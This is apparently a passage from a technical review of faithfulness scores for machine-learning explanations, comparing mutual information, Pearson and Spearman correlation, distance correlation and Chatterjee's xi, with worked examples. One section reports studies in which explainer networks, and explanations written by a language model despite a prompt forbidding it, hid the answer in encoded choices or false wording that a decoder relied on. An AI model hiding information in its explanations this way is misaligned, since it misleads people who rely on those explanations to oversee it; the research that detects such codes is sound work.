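Mutual information gives all three explanations the maximum score when the tester removes one feature at a time, and equal scores when the tester removes two. Over all seven removals, it ranks them in the same order as r. Occlusion-1 scores lowest because its attributions sum to zero both for feature 1, whose removal has no effect, and for features 1 and 2 together, whose removal lowers the output by 1. No rule can recover the change in output from that sum, so the lower score reflects a real fault in the explanation.

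An explanation can avoid this fault without describing the model. Attributions of 1, 2 and 4 have a different sum for each of the seven groups of features, so the sum identifies the group. Once the input and baseline are fixed, the group determines the prediction change. These attributions therefore get the maximum of 1.84 bits here, and they would get the maximum for any other three-feature model. Randomly chosen decimals would almost always do the same. In practice, estimators treat nearby values as similar, which makes it harder to get a high score this way, but the score then depends on how finely the estimator distinguishes values.

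Mutual information measures whether some rule could recover the prediction changes from the attribution sums, so it is better at ruling explanations out than at confirming them. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, a forecast based only on an attribution sum cannot carry more information about the prediction change than the sum does. No rule will therefore predict the changes well from the sums if the mutual information is near zero. Even when mutual information is high, the ordinary reading of the sums may still be wrong.

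### Whether a reader could learn the rule

One defence of mutual information is that readers could learn the rule that connects attributions to prediction changes. This is plausible if the rule is simple and the same for every input. For example, if a method gives every attribution the wrong sign, readers only need to reverse the signs. But then the developer could correct the attributions before publishing the explanation and test them with r or infidelity.

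The rule is less stable in the redundant-feature example. When feature 3 adds 0.3, it has the smallest attribution, even though it is the only feature whose removal changes the output. When it adds 0.7, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so it has the largest. A reader could handle both inputs by reading 0.5 as "no effect" and any other value as the size of the change. That rule fails when feature 3 adds 0.5, because all three attributions are equal and their mutual information with the changes is zero.

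Readers would also need to learn the rule from examples that pair attribution sums with the prediction changes that followed each removal, and anyone who can run those removals has less need of the explanation. If the tester calculates mutual information separately for each input, the rule can differ from one input to the next, and no reader could learn such rules in advance. A better test of this defence would fit one rule on some inputs and measure its errors on others.

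A reader that learns its rule during training can learn to decode the answer from which features were selected. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which trains one network to select a few features of each input and a second to predict the explained model's output from them. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues had L2X select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The second network still identified the digit with 96% accuracy, which one pixel's value could not support. The first network was classifying the digit itself and encoding the answer in its choice of pixel, and the second had learned to decode it. Jethani and colleagues prove that selecting one feature is enough to encode the class if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

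Anyone who saw the selected pixel without knowing the code would wrongly conclude that its value mattered. Jethani and colleagues therefore propose EVAL-X, which replaces the second network with one trained on random selections of features, so it cannot learn the code. But Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, 2024) prove that EVAL-X and two other scores do not reliably rank explanations without such codes above explanations with them. They developed a score that does, and used it on explanations that a language model wrote for the sentiment of film reviews. They report that these explanations contained codes even though the prompt asked for explanations without them.

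Codes can also arise in explanations written in words. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) studied pairs of networks in which one describes a model's internal state in text and the other reconstructs the state from that text. On artificial data whose true content was known, all five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructing network with one that had never seen the first network's descriptions. In the parts of the text that contained codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

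These studies tested selected features and text, not attribution sums, so they are only indirect evidence about mutual information as a faithfulness score. But a person reading an explanation, much like Dingeto's substitute network, lacks the shared training that produced the code.

### Comparing values without a fixed maximum

A mutual information value is also hard to interpret alone, because its maximum varies. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either quantity, so the maximum was 0.918 bits for the three single removals in the redundant-feature example and 2 bits for the four in the first table. For continuous quantities, an exact relation has infinite mutual information.

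Normalised versions of mutual information range from 0 to 1. One divides by H(D), which gives the share of the uncertainty about prediction changes that the attribution sums remove. Another divides by √(H(A) × H(D)), which treats attribution sums and prediction changes alike. On single removals, the Shapley values score 1 on both versions, but one-sided credit scores 1 on the first and 0.76 on the second, because it gives features 1 and 2 different attributions although removing either has the same effect. A normalised score is therefore ambiguous unless the tester states the divisor. Neither version shows whether the relationship is positive or negative, or works directly for continuous quantities, whose entropies can be zero or negative.

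For continuous quantities, the normal distribution provides a way to compare mutual information with r. If A and D are jointly normal, their mutual information in nats is

I = −½ ln(1 − r²).

| r | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.208 |
| 0.9 | 0.830 | 1.198 |
| 0.99 | 1.959 | 2.826 |

Increasing |r| from 0.9 to 0.99 adds more mutual information than increasing it from 0 to 0.9, so a few inputs with nearly perfect relations can dominate an average. Solving the formula for r gives |r| = √(1 − e^(−2I)), which converts any mutual information to a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.3 nats in the gene data correspond to an |r| of 0.67.

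This conversion is only a guide when the data are not normal. Kraskov and colleagues claimed that the formula gives the lowest mutual information possible for a given r, whatever the distributions. Grassberger, a co-author of that claim, later showed with Foster that it is wrong, although it holds if A and D each have a normal distribution. In their counterexample, nearly all the pairs lie at one point and a small share lies in a tight cluster elsewhere. As the cluster tightens, r approaches 1, but the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of whether a pair is in the cluster. If 1% of the pairs are in it, the limit is 0.08 bits.

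Pearson's r can be high when mutual information is low. Foster and Grassberger consider this unlikely in real applications except where there are outliers, but a dominant word in a text can be such an outlier. Suppose one word in a hundred determines a prediction, and an explanation identifies it but gives the other words tiny attributions unrelated to their tiny effects. When words are removed one at a time, r is close to 1 but the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits. Mutual information weights an effect by how often it occurs, regardless of its size, so it can be low even when the explanation correctly identifies the word that determines the prediction.

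Rank correlation gives a more general lower limit on mutual information. For continuous quantities without ties, Foster and Grassberger calculate that a Spearman correlation of 0.80 guarantees mutual information of at least 0.47 nats, and a correlation of 0.52 guarantees at least 0.15 nats. Mutual information well above the limit suggests a relationship that Spearman correlation doesn't capture, such as a V-shaped one.

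Another possible replacement is the maximal information coefficient, a statistic based on mutual information that runs from 0 to 1. Its inventors claimed it was "equitable", meaning it gives equally noisy relations similar scores whatever their shape. Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, proved that no non-trivial measure meets the inventors' definition, and proposed another based on the data processing inequality. Mutual information satisfies this new definition, so replacing it with the maximal information coefficient gains a fixed scale but loses this form of equitability.

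### Three quantities with the same name

Research on explanations uses mutual information in several ways, and a result about one use is not evidence about the others.

| Mutual information between | What varies | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution sums and prediction changes | Which features the tester removes | Some rule recovers the changes from the sums |
| Selected features and the model's output | The input | The selected features are enough to predict the output well |
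| A feature representation and the target | The input | The representation keeps information about the target |

Mutual information could replace r in the removal tests described so far only if it were measured between attribution sums and prediction changes. No published faithfulness score for attributions appears to do this, though the substitution would be easy. *DeepFaith* (2025) describes several common scores as correlations between attribution sums and the effects of removal, and does not specify which correlation measure to use. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), the review behind the DFKI catalogue, sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. The catalogue's entry on mutual information is about mutual information between the explanation and the model's output instead, and it cites only Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez. The case for or against using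 mutual information with attributions therefore depends on mathematics and constructed examples. A pointwise variant is already used for descriptions of individual neurons.

*GLANCE* (2022) proposes normalised mutual information between a classifier's internal representation and the explanations as a faithfulness metric. A high value would show that the explanations vary with that representation, but not that their attributions match the effects of removing features.

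L2X maximises the mutual information I(X_S; Y), where X_S contains the values of the k features selected for each input and Y is the explained model's output. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible selector chooses, for each input x, the set S of k features with the lowest expected value of log(1/P(Y | x_S)). These features make the model's output least surprising, on average, to someone who sees only them.

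Mutual information is calculated for a group of features as a whole, so it can detect interactions that a sum of attributions cannot represent. Suppose two features are independent fair coin flips, and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is heads. Neither feature alone provides any information about the output, but together they provide 1 bit. Chen and colleagues included a continuous version of this problem in their tests.

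A removal test with a fixed baseline does not generally measure mutual information. Mutual information depends on P(Y | x_S), which is the model's output averaged over the values that the missing features could plausibly take, given the ones that remain. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds that precise connections to information theory exist only if features are removed in this way. Blacking out pixels instead substitutes a single value. L2X approximates P(Y | x_S) with its second network, which allows the two networks to develop a code.

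Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez apply mutual information to an earlier step, in which a feature extractor converts the original input X into a representation Z that is easier for people to understand. They use I(X; Z) to measure how much detail the representation keeps, with lower values indicating simpler and broader explanations. They use I(Z; Y), where Y is the target, to measure fidelity. Discarding too much detail lowers I(Z; Y), so the user has to balance simplicity against fidelity.

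They tested these measures on LIME with a decision tree that uses 10 measurements of the writing to predict which of 12 copyists wrote a passage of a twelfth-century bible. Limiting the tree to a depth of five kept its rules readable, though its accuracy was only 60%. Y was the tree's prediction, so they could compare LIME's explanation of one prediction with the rules the tree had used to make it. They tried three extractors. Identity left the measurements unchanged, Random replaced three randomly chosen measurements with an extreme value, and Entropy divided each measurement into a few ranges. The table gives averages over 50 runs. R² measures how well LIME's linear approximation fitted the tree's probabilities.

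| Measure | Identity | Random | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X; Z), detail kept | 8.80 | 3.70 | 0.92 |
| I(Z; Y), fidelity | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| R² of LIME | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

With Identity, LIME ranked all the measurements in the relevant rules highest and gave them the right signs. With Random, the extractor overwrote the distance between columns, which the tree needed for this prediction, and LIME got several signs wrong. Entropy had the lowest mutual information on both measures, yet its explanation agreed with the tree's rules better than Random's did. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez warn that the mutual information value "may not monotonically correlate with the degree of inaccuracy". R² was also misleading, since it was highest for the worst explanation.

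The mismatch arises partly because mutual information is an average over the data set, while LIME was explaining one prediction. Random kept enough information to reproduce the tree's predictions on average, but this passage was an exception. Estimation error also matters. The estimated I(Z; Y) is 0.51 for Random and 0.49 for Identity, but the true value for Random cannot be higher, because random replacement cannot add information about the tree's prediction. A difference of 0.02 between extractors is therefore too small to interpret.

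I(Z; Y) depends only on the representation Z and the target Y, so LIME, SHAP and random attributions would all get the same value if they used the same features. It can help a developer choose features for an explanation, but it cannot show which attributions for those features are faithful. The experiment covers only one prediction by one model, but more data would not remove this limitation.

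## Estimating the scores from a limited number of perturbations

The earlier worked examples were small enough to list every removal. A real image has too many, so the tester uses a sample. Quantus draws 100 random subsets per input by default. A sample of that size gives a usable but imprecise estimate of the correlation. The estimate of mutual information can be badly misleading, depending on the estimation method.

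### How precise a correlation is

Suppose 100 random subsets give r = 0.5. The usual way to find a 95% interval uses a transformation introduced by the statistician Ronald Fisher,

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ).

For m independent pairs with sample Pearson correlation r, the Fisher transform z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(m − 3). If r is 0.5 and m is 100, z is ½ ln 3, or 0.549, and its standard deviation is 1/√97, or 0.102. The approximate 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard deviations either side, from 0.350 to 0.748. Converting these endpoints back gives an interval for r of about 0.34 to 0.63.

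For Spearman correlation, *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* describes an interval that replaces the variance 1/(m − 3) with (1 + ρ²/2)/(m − 3). With ρ = 0.5 and 100 pairs, this interval runs from 0.33 to 0.64, so ranking loses little precision. Both intervals shrink slowly as the sample grows. Narrowing the Pearson interval to 0.05 on each side takes about 870 removals.

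Fisher's interval assumes that the pairs are independent and roughly jointly normal. Subsets drawn independently at random meet the first condition even if they share features. Joint normality is less likely to hold. If one word dominates a text, a few removals have huge effects and the rest almost none, and the true uncertainty can be much larger than the formula gives. A tester can check by bootstrapping, that is, repeatedly drawing 100 pairs with replacement from the original 100 and recomputing r each time. Bootstrapping is also useful for Spearman correlation when there are ties. *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman's Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support* found that an approximation built into MATLAB differed considerably from the bootstrap on variables with few distinct values.

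The interval covers only the luck of which subsets the tester drew. A different baseline or subset size could move r well outside it.

A tester can compare two explanations more precisely by scoring both on the same removals, so overlapping intervals do not show that the explanations are equally good. Suppose the explanations score 0.5 and 0.6. If each is scored on a separate set of 100 removals, the difference is only about one standard error. If both are scored on the same 100 removals and their attribution sums have a correlation of 0.9, the difference is 2.7 standard errors, according to a standard formula for correlations that share a variable.

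Differences between small average scores can also be noise. A Quantus tutorial varies the settings of faithfulness correlation on 200 small photographs. In one setting, with two pixels removed at a time and 100 removals per photograph, the average Pearson correlation is 0.030 for Saliency and 0.019 for Integrated Gradients. Sampling the removals alone gives each average a standard error of about 0.007, so the gap of 0.011 is about one standard error of the difference. The tutorial ranks the methods within each setting to see how much the settings matter, and some of the changes in rank may be noise.

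None of these intervals applies to the single-feature design when the tester removes every feature once. The pairs are then the whole population for that input, not a random sample, so r has no sampling error if the model is deterministic and the baseline is fixed. For example, explanation Q's r of −0.10 on four features is exact. With so few features, an explanation can still score high by chance. A random ranking of four features has a 4% chance of a perfect Spearman correlation.

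### Histogram bias in mutual information

Sampling error in r goes in both directions and largely cancels over many inputs. The simplest estimate of mutual information has an error that is mostly upward. The tester divides the attribution sums into a bins and the prediction changes into b bins, counts the pairs in each cell of the resulting grid, and puts the observed shares into the definition of mutual information. Even if the two quantities are unrelated, chance leaves some cells fuller than others, and the formula counts this unevenness as information. To a first approximation, the bias for independent data is

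(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2m) nats.

With a 10-by-10 grid and 100 pairs, this is 81/200, or 0.405 nats. Under the formula for normal data, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75, although the true value is zero.

This figure is rough because the approximation assumes many pairs per cell, and here the average is one. If each of the ten bins on either side holds exactly ten values, the average estimate over all possible pairings can be calculated exactly and is 0.50 nats. Subtracting the first-order bias would leave 0.09 nats, which still looks like a correlation of 0.41. Kraskov and colleagues warn that the first correction is often insufficient.

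Using fewer bins reduces the bias. A 3-by-3 grid has a first-order bias of 0.02 nats, but it limits the mutual information estimate to ln 3, or 1.10 nats, however strong the relation is. Reducing the bias to 0.01 nats with the 10-by-10 grid would take about 4,000 removals per input.

### Nearest neighbours and shuffled pairs

Kraskov and colleagues avoid fixed bins by letting the spacing of the data set the scale. After rescaling both quantities to the same variance, the tester takes each pair in turn and finds its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their gap in attribution sum and their gap in prediction change. The tester then counts the other pairs that lie closer than this distance in attribution sum alone, n_A, and in prediction change alone, n_D. The estimate is

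I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(m) − average of [ ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_D + 1) ],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large values.

When attribution sums and prediction changes are closely related, pairs with similar sums also have similar changes, so the counts are small and the estimate is high. With 100 pairs and k = 3, counts of 15 in both directions give an estimate of 0.04 nats, and counts of 5 give 2.11 nats.

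In every case where Kraskov and colleagues simulated independent variables, the estimates of mutual information averaged zero to within statistical error, although individual estimates still vary. They conjecture that this holds for independent variables in general but have no proof. They recommend k between 2 and 4 for measuring mutual information, because estimates are noisier when k is small and more biased when it is large. For testing independence, k can be as large as half the number of pairs.

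The method has three weaknesses that matter for removal tests. First, it treats the data as evenly spread within each neighbourhood, which fails when the pairs lie along a thin line. An exact relation has infinite mutual information, but with 100 pairs and k = 3 the estimate cannot exceed 3.68 nats. Second, ties make the neighbour counts unreliable, and many removals may leave the output exactly unchanged. Kraskov and colleagues suggest adding noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to separate tied values. Third, an invertible transformation can change the estimate, although it leaves the true mutual information unchanged. On one very skewed distribution, the method failed until Kraskov and colleagues took logarithms. Drops in a saturated probability are skewed in a similar way, so log-odds or ranks are safer.

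The tester can check any of these estimates by shuffling, which means pairing the two lists of numbers at random, recomputing the score, and repeating this a few hundred times. The shuffled values show what the estimator returns when there is no relation, given the same number of pairs, the same bins and the same ties. For the 10-by-10 grid, they would average about 0.50 nats, so a real estimate of 0.55 would be weak evidence of a relation. With 199 shuffles, an estimate above all the shuffled values has a p-value of 1/200.

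Subtracting the shuffled average is not a general correction, because the bias depends on the strength of the relation. If the two lists have the same order and ten values in each bin, the histogram estimate is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is correct for the binned data. Subtracting 0.50 would lower it to 1.80, which is too low. A higher score than the shuffled lists also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since an explanation with every sign reversed would score higher than them too.

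Better estimators cannot remove every limit. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from m samples and is right at least 99% of the time for every distribution. It proves that, when m is at least 50, the bound is at most 2 ln m + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%. The proof replaces the many rare outcomes of a distribution with a limited number of equally likely ones. The new distribution has much lower entropy, but a small sample would probably contain none of these outcomes twice, so it could not distinguish the two distributions. A bound that is valid for both must therefore stay low.

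With 100 removals the limit is 14.2 nats, far more than a faithfulness test needs to establish. In the formula for normal data, it corresponds to an r within one part in a trillion of 1. The theorem therefore rules out certifying a nearly exact relation without further assumptions, but it does not explain why 100 pairs give poor estimates of moderate values. It also does not imply that a bound of 1 or 2 nats is achievable.

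### Distance correlation

A tester can use distance correlation to detect relations that are not monotonic without estimating mutual information. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced this statistic, which measures whether removals with very different attribution sums also tend to have very different prediction changes.

The tester makes an m-by-m table of the absolute differences between the attribution sums of every two removals. From each entry, the tester subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds the mean of the whole table. Call the results a_jl, and let b_jl be the same for prediction changes. Distance correlation is the square root of

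Σ a_jl b_jl / √( Σ a_jl² × Σ b_jl² ).

Some definitions omit the final square root, so papers need to state which version they report.

The coefficient ranges from 0 to 1. Its true value is 0 only if the two quantities are independent, and its sample value is 1 only if they have an exact linear relation, rising or falling. Like mutual information, it therefore does not show the direction of the relation, but it still penalises curvature, as r does. Computing it from ranks removes the penalty for an increasing curve.

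For jointly normal data, distance correlation never exceeds |r|, and it is 0.45 when r is 0.5. In simulations by Székely and colleagues with five-dimensional normal data, its power to detect a relation was close to that of the likelihood ratio test, the best test for that case. They set the threshold by shuffling the data. With 100 observations of unrelated variables and a nominal error rate of 10%, the distance correlation test wrongly reported a relation 10.2% of the time.

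Shuffling is necessary because small samples inflate distance correlation. In the earlier V-shaped example with five removals, where r is 0, distance correlation is 0.53. Random pairings of the same attributions and changes give a higher root-mean-square value, 0.68. Even with 100 unrelated normal pairs, a typical value is about 0.18.

### Chatterjee's ξ

Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, proposed another alternative, written ξ. The tester sorts the removals by attribution sum and writes down the ranks R₁, …, R_m of their prediction changes in that order. Without ties,

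ξ = 1 − 3 Σ |Rⱼ₊₁ − Rⱼ| / (m² − 1),

where the sum runs over neighbouring removals. If the attribution sum determines the prediction change through a reasonably smooth rule, neighbours have similar ranks and ξ is high. As m grows, ξ approaches 0 if and only if the quantities are independent, and 1 if and only if the prediction change is a function of the attribution sum. Exchanging the two quantities asks a different question and can change the answer greatly. In Francis Galton's data on sweet peas, ξ is 0.11 for predicting the daughter plants' pea size from the mother plants', and 0.92 for the reverse.

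ξ uses ranks, so it is robust to outliers and to curvature in an increasing relation, but it does not distinguish rising relations from falling ones. On the four single-feature removals in the first table, explanation P scores 0.40 and still scores 0.40 when the sign of every attribution is reversed. A negative ξ does not indicate a falling relation. Explanation Q scores −0.20 because its neighbouring ranks differ widely.

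P scores only 0.40 because the largest possible ξ without ties is (m − 2)/(m + 1), which is 0.40 for 4 pairs, 0.86 for 20 and 0.97 for 100. *A Simple Bias Reduction for Chatterjee's Correlation* (Dalitz, Arning and Goebbels, 2023) divides ξ by this maximum. In the paper's simulations, this nearly eliminated the bias for monotonic relations even in small samples, but helped less with other shapes. On the V-shaped example, ξ is 0 with five pairs and 0.94 with 101 evenly spaced ones.

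A more serious drawback is that ξ is weak at detecting ordinary rising relations. With 100 unrelated pairs and no ties, ξ has a standard deviation of about 0.063, so 95% of values fall below about 0.10. (Chatterjee's paper prints 0.066 for this threshold, which does not follow from its own theorem.) For normal data with r = 0.5, the true ξ is only 0.14, just over two standard deviations from zero, whereas r is five of its own standard deviations from zero. In Chatterjee's simulations with 100 pairs, ξ detected oscillating relations better than distance correlation and three other measures, but linear and other smooth relations worse. Its other advantage is speed, which hardly matters at this sample size because running the model on 100 altered inputs usually takes far longer than computing any of these coefficients.

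The table compares the coefficients on normal data. For 100 unrelated pairs, the last column gives a coefficient's mean and standard deviation if the mean is near zero, and a typical value otherwise.

| Coefficient | Keeps the sign | True value when r = 0.5 | 100 unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Yes | 0.50 | 0 ± 0.10 |
| Spearman correlation | Yes | 0.48 | 0 ± 0.10 |
| Distance correlation | No | 0.45 | 0.18 |
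| ξ | No | 0.14 | 0 ± 0.06 |
| Mutual information, 10-by-10 grid | No | 0.14 nats before binning | 0.50 nats |

Statisticians have tried to improve ξ in several ways. *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021) compares each observation with many neighbours instead of one, which recovers most of the lost power. *On relationships between Chatterjee's and Spearman's correlation coefficients* (2023) combines ξ with Spearman correlation in a single test and recommends shuffling for samples below about 30.

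Siburg (2026), in *The monotone part of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, addresses ξ's lack of direction by separating out the part of ξ that an increasing relation can explain. This part is about 0.32 for a V-shaped relation, where ξ is 1 and Spearman correlation is 0. It is 0 for a purely decreasing relation, so an explanation with reversed signs would no longer score well. This is the most relevant correction to ξ for a faithfulness test, but Spearman correlation is already enough for a tester who only wants to know whether larger attribution sums go with larger changes. Siburg makes the same point about measuring increasing relations in general.

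The ordinary bootstrap does not work for ξ. Dalitz and colleagues found that its confidence intervals almost never contained the true value and, for continuous data, did not include the estimate itself. Drawing with replacement produces copies of the same pair, which sit next to each other in the sorted list with identical ranks and push ξ up. Dalitz and colleagues recommend drawing smaller samples without replacement. Copies also distort nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information, because the distance between them is zero.

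### Averaging over inputs or pooling the pairs

A test usually covers many inputs. The tester can compute a coefficient for each input and average them, as Ancona and colleagues did, or pool all the pairs and compute one coefficient. The two methods can give results with opposite signs. Suppose the tester makes three removals on each of two inputs.

| | Attribution sums | Prediction changes | r |
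|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Input 2 | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 | −1 |
| All six pairs | | | 0.95 |

The average is −1, because the explanation orders the removals backwards on both inputs. The pooled r is 0.95, because input 2 has both larger attributions and larger changes. The pooled Spearman correlation is also positive, at 0.54. The average is the better score for a user who wants to know which features mattered for one prediction. The pooled value is relevant to someone who compares amounts across predictions, but it can be high even when the explanation fails completely within each prediction.

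Shuffling only within each input exposes the problem. In the example, the pooled r then averages 0.97, slightly above the real value of 0.95, so the explanation's ordering of removals contributes nothing to the 0.95. Shuffling across inputs would break the link between large attributions and large changes, and the 0.95 would look like evidence for the explanation.

Pooling can also make a result look too precise, because pairs from the same input share a model response and an explanation and so aren't independent. With 200 inputs and 100 removals each, Fisher's formula would treat all 20,000 pairs as independent and give an interval of about 0.01 on each side of an r of 0.5. If the per-input coefficients average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is 0.3/√200, or 0.021, which gives an interval of about 0.04 on each side. Most of the variation in the coefficients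 comes from real differences between inputs, so even unlimited removals per input would barely reduce the standard error, whereas using 400 inputs would reduce it to 0.015.

Averaging over inputs does not reduce the bias. If the tester uses a 10-by-10 grid with 100 removals on each of 200 inputs, and the attributions have no relation to the changes, the average will be close to 0.50 nats with a small standard error. Pooling the 20,000 pairs would cut the first-order bias to 0.002 nats, but the estimate would then include differences between inputs. A nearest-neighbour estimate for each input, compared with shuffles within that input, avoids both problems but takes more computation.

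Researchers should also state how they handle inputs on which a coefficient is undefined. If an explanation gives every feature the same attribution on a quarter of the inputs and those inputs are left out, its average score covers only the inputs where its attributions differ between features.

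## Comparisons on neuron descriptions and other kinds of explanation

The most direct comparison of Pearson and Spearman correlation comes from work on a different kind of explanation, a short description of what a single neuron in a network responds to. A faithful description should let a reader predict which inputs the neuron responds to strongly, so testers make these predictions and correlate them with the neuron's actual outputs, called activations.

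*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* gives the example description "activates on legal terminology". For the sentence "the lawyer went to the court", a language model that sees only this description might predict activations of 10 for "lawyer", 8 for "court" and 0 for the other words. If the neuron responds only to "lawyer", the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.73.

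### The first automated scores

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored each description by Pearson correlation. According to OpenAI's summary, which has the same title, most of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

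A more direct test would replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones inside the model and measure how much the model's output changes. According to *Automated Interpretability*, this takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation because they found it a reasonable proxy. This supports using a correlation but gives no reason to prefer Pearson over Spearman.

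Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used Spearman correlation to score descriptions of the features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from a small language model. For each feature, the language model Claude predicted activations from its description for 60 excerpts of nine tokens, and the score was the Spearman correlation between the 540 predicted activations and the actual ones. If Claude predicted the same value for every token, the correlation was undefined and they recorded a zero.

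Bricken and colleagues explain their choice of excerpts in more detail than their choice of coefficient. Bills and colleagues had scored each neuron on a mixture of random excerpts and the excerpts that activated it most. Bricken and colleagues objected that, for a rarely active feature, this mostly tests whether the description distinguishes large activations from zero. They drew half of their excerpts from across the feature's whole range of activation. They also computed Pearson correlations for comparison with Bills and colleagues, and found the distributions and conclusions almost identical. The coefficient therefore mattered little on their data, which contained many intermediate activations.

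### Missing and extra labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that researchers were scoring neuron descriptions with many different metrics, often without justifying the choice. It compares 18 metrics, each of which takes two lists: the neuron's activations on a set of inputs, and labels that record whether each input contains the described concept.

Recall and precision can each give a perfect score to an inaccurate description. In one example, a neuron responds to pets, and the inputs are photographs of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the description, is perfect for "animal", which is too general. Precision, the share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron, is perfect for "dog", which is too specific. Human raters who see only strongly activating inputs are measuring recall alone.

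Two tests generalise this example. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the correct concept's positive labels, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test randomly adds positive labels until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too general. Either change makes the description worse, so a reliable metric should give it a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric had to show this drop for over 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from eight settings in vision and language and on simulated neurons that matched their concept exactly.

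They also checked whether each metric could pick out the correct description of neurons with known functions, such as the output neuron for a class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate description and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the scores separated correct pairs from incorrect ones. This area is 1 for perfect separation and close to 0 for guessing, because nearly all pairs are incorrect. The table gives the results on real neurons for some metrics. "Oversampled" means that half the inputs came from those that activated the neuron most.

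| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known functions, area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Pearson, oversampled | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |
| Spearman, oversampled | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.342 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| F1 score (combines recall and precision) | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
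| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.800 |

Five metrics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the closely related intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve used as a metric in its own right. Pearson correlation had the best average on neurons of known function. Cosine similarity came close, at 0.867, but it is fragile because, unlike Pearson correlation, it doesn't subtract the averages. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one of their models, cosine similarity's area fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while Pearson correlation's stayed the same.

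Pearson did worse than the precision-recall metric in three settings where the labels were estimates from an image-recognition model instead of the data set's own annotations. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that neurons with known functions are mostly output neurons, which may differ from the hidden neurons that researchers usually want to describe. They are more confident about the label tests, though passing them is only a minimum requirement.

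### Why Spearman correlation scored so low

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute Spearman correlation's failure to the many inputs that neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept. A neuron that detects one of a thousand classes barely activates on 99.9% of photographs, but its activations on them still differ slightly. As with the minor words in the *Rashomon* example, ranking makes these slight differences count as much as large ones.

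Suppose a neuron responds to dogs, and a tester has 20 photographs. The two photographs of dogs produce activations of 0.95 and 0.90, and the other 18 produce activations from 0.018 down to 0.001 in steps of 0.001. The eight photographs taken outdoors happen to have the third- to tenth-highest activations. The table compares two descriptions, with tied labels sharing their average rank.

| Description | Activations on photographs that fit | Pearson | Spearman |
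|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.95 and 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Outdoor scenes | 0.018 down to 0.011 | −0.26 | 0.57 |

Spearman correlation prefers the wrong description because the order of the near-zero activations counts for more than the gap between 0.018 and 0.90. It also penalises the right description for being about something rare. If a share p of the inputs contains the concept and these inputs have the highest activations, with no ties among the activations, the Spearman correlation is approximately

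√( 3p(1 − p) ).

The highest possible score is 0.87, when half of the inputs contain the concept. The maximum falls to 0.52 when one input in ten contains it and to 0.05 when one in a thousand does, so even a perfect description of a rare concept scores near zero.

This account is correct, but it does not explain all of the published figures. On the simulated neurons, the activations and the labels are all either 0 or 1. When each list has only two values, Spearman correlation with averaged ties is identical to Pearson correlation, so the two metrics should have passed or failed together. But when one input in a thousand contained the concept, erasing half the labels lowered the rescaled Pearson score by 0.147 and the Spearman score by 0.0006. The calculation must have given tied values different ranks, for example by their position in the list, which adds arbitrary differences to the ranking.

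The same problem affects real neurons with yes-or-no labels. When all concepts are equally common, Spearman correlation with averaged ties ranks neuron-description pairs in the same order as one of the other 17 metrics, the chance that an input with the concept activates the neuron more than an input without it. For the output neurons of an image classifier with 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, the published area for Spearman was 0.002, while the area for the other metric was 0.94. With averaged ties, the two areas should have been nearly equal.

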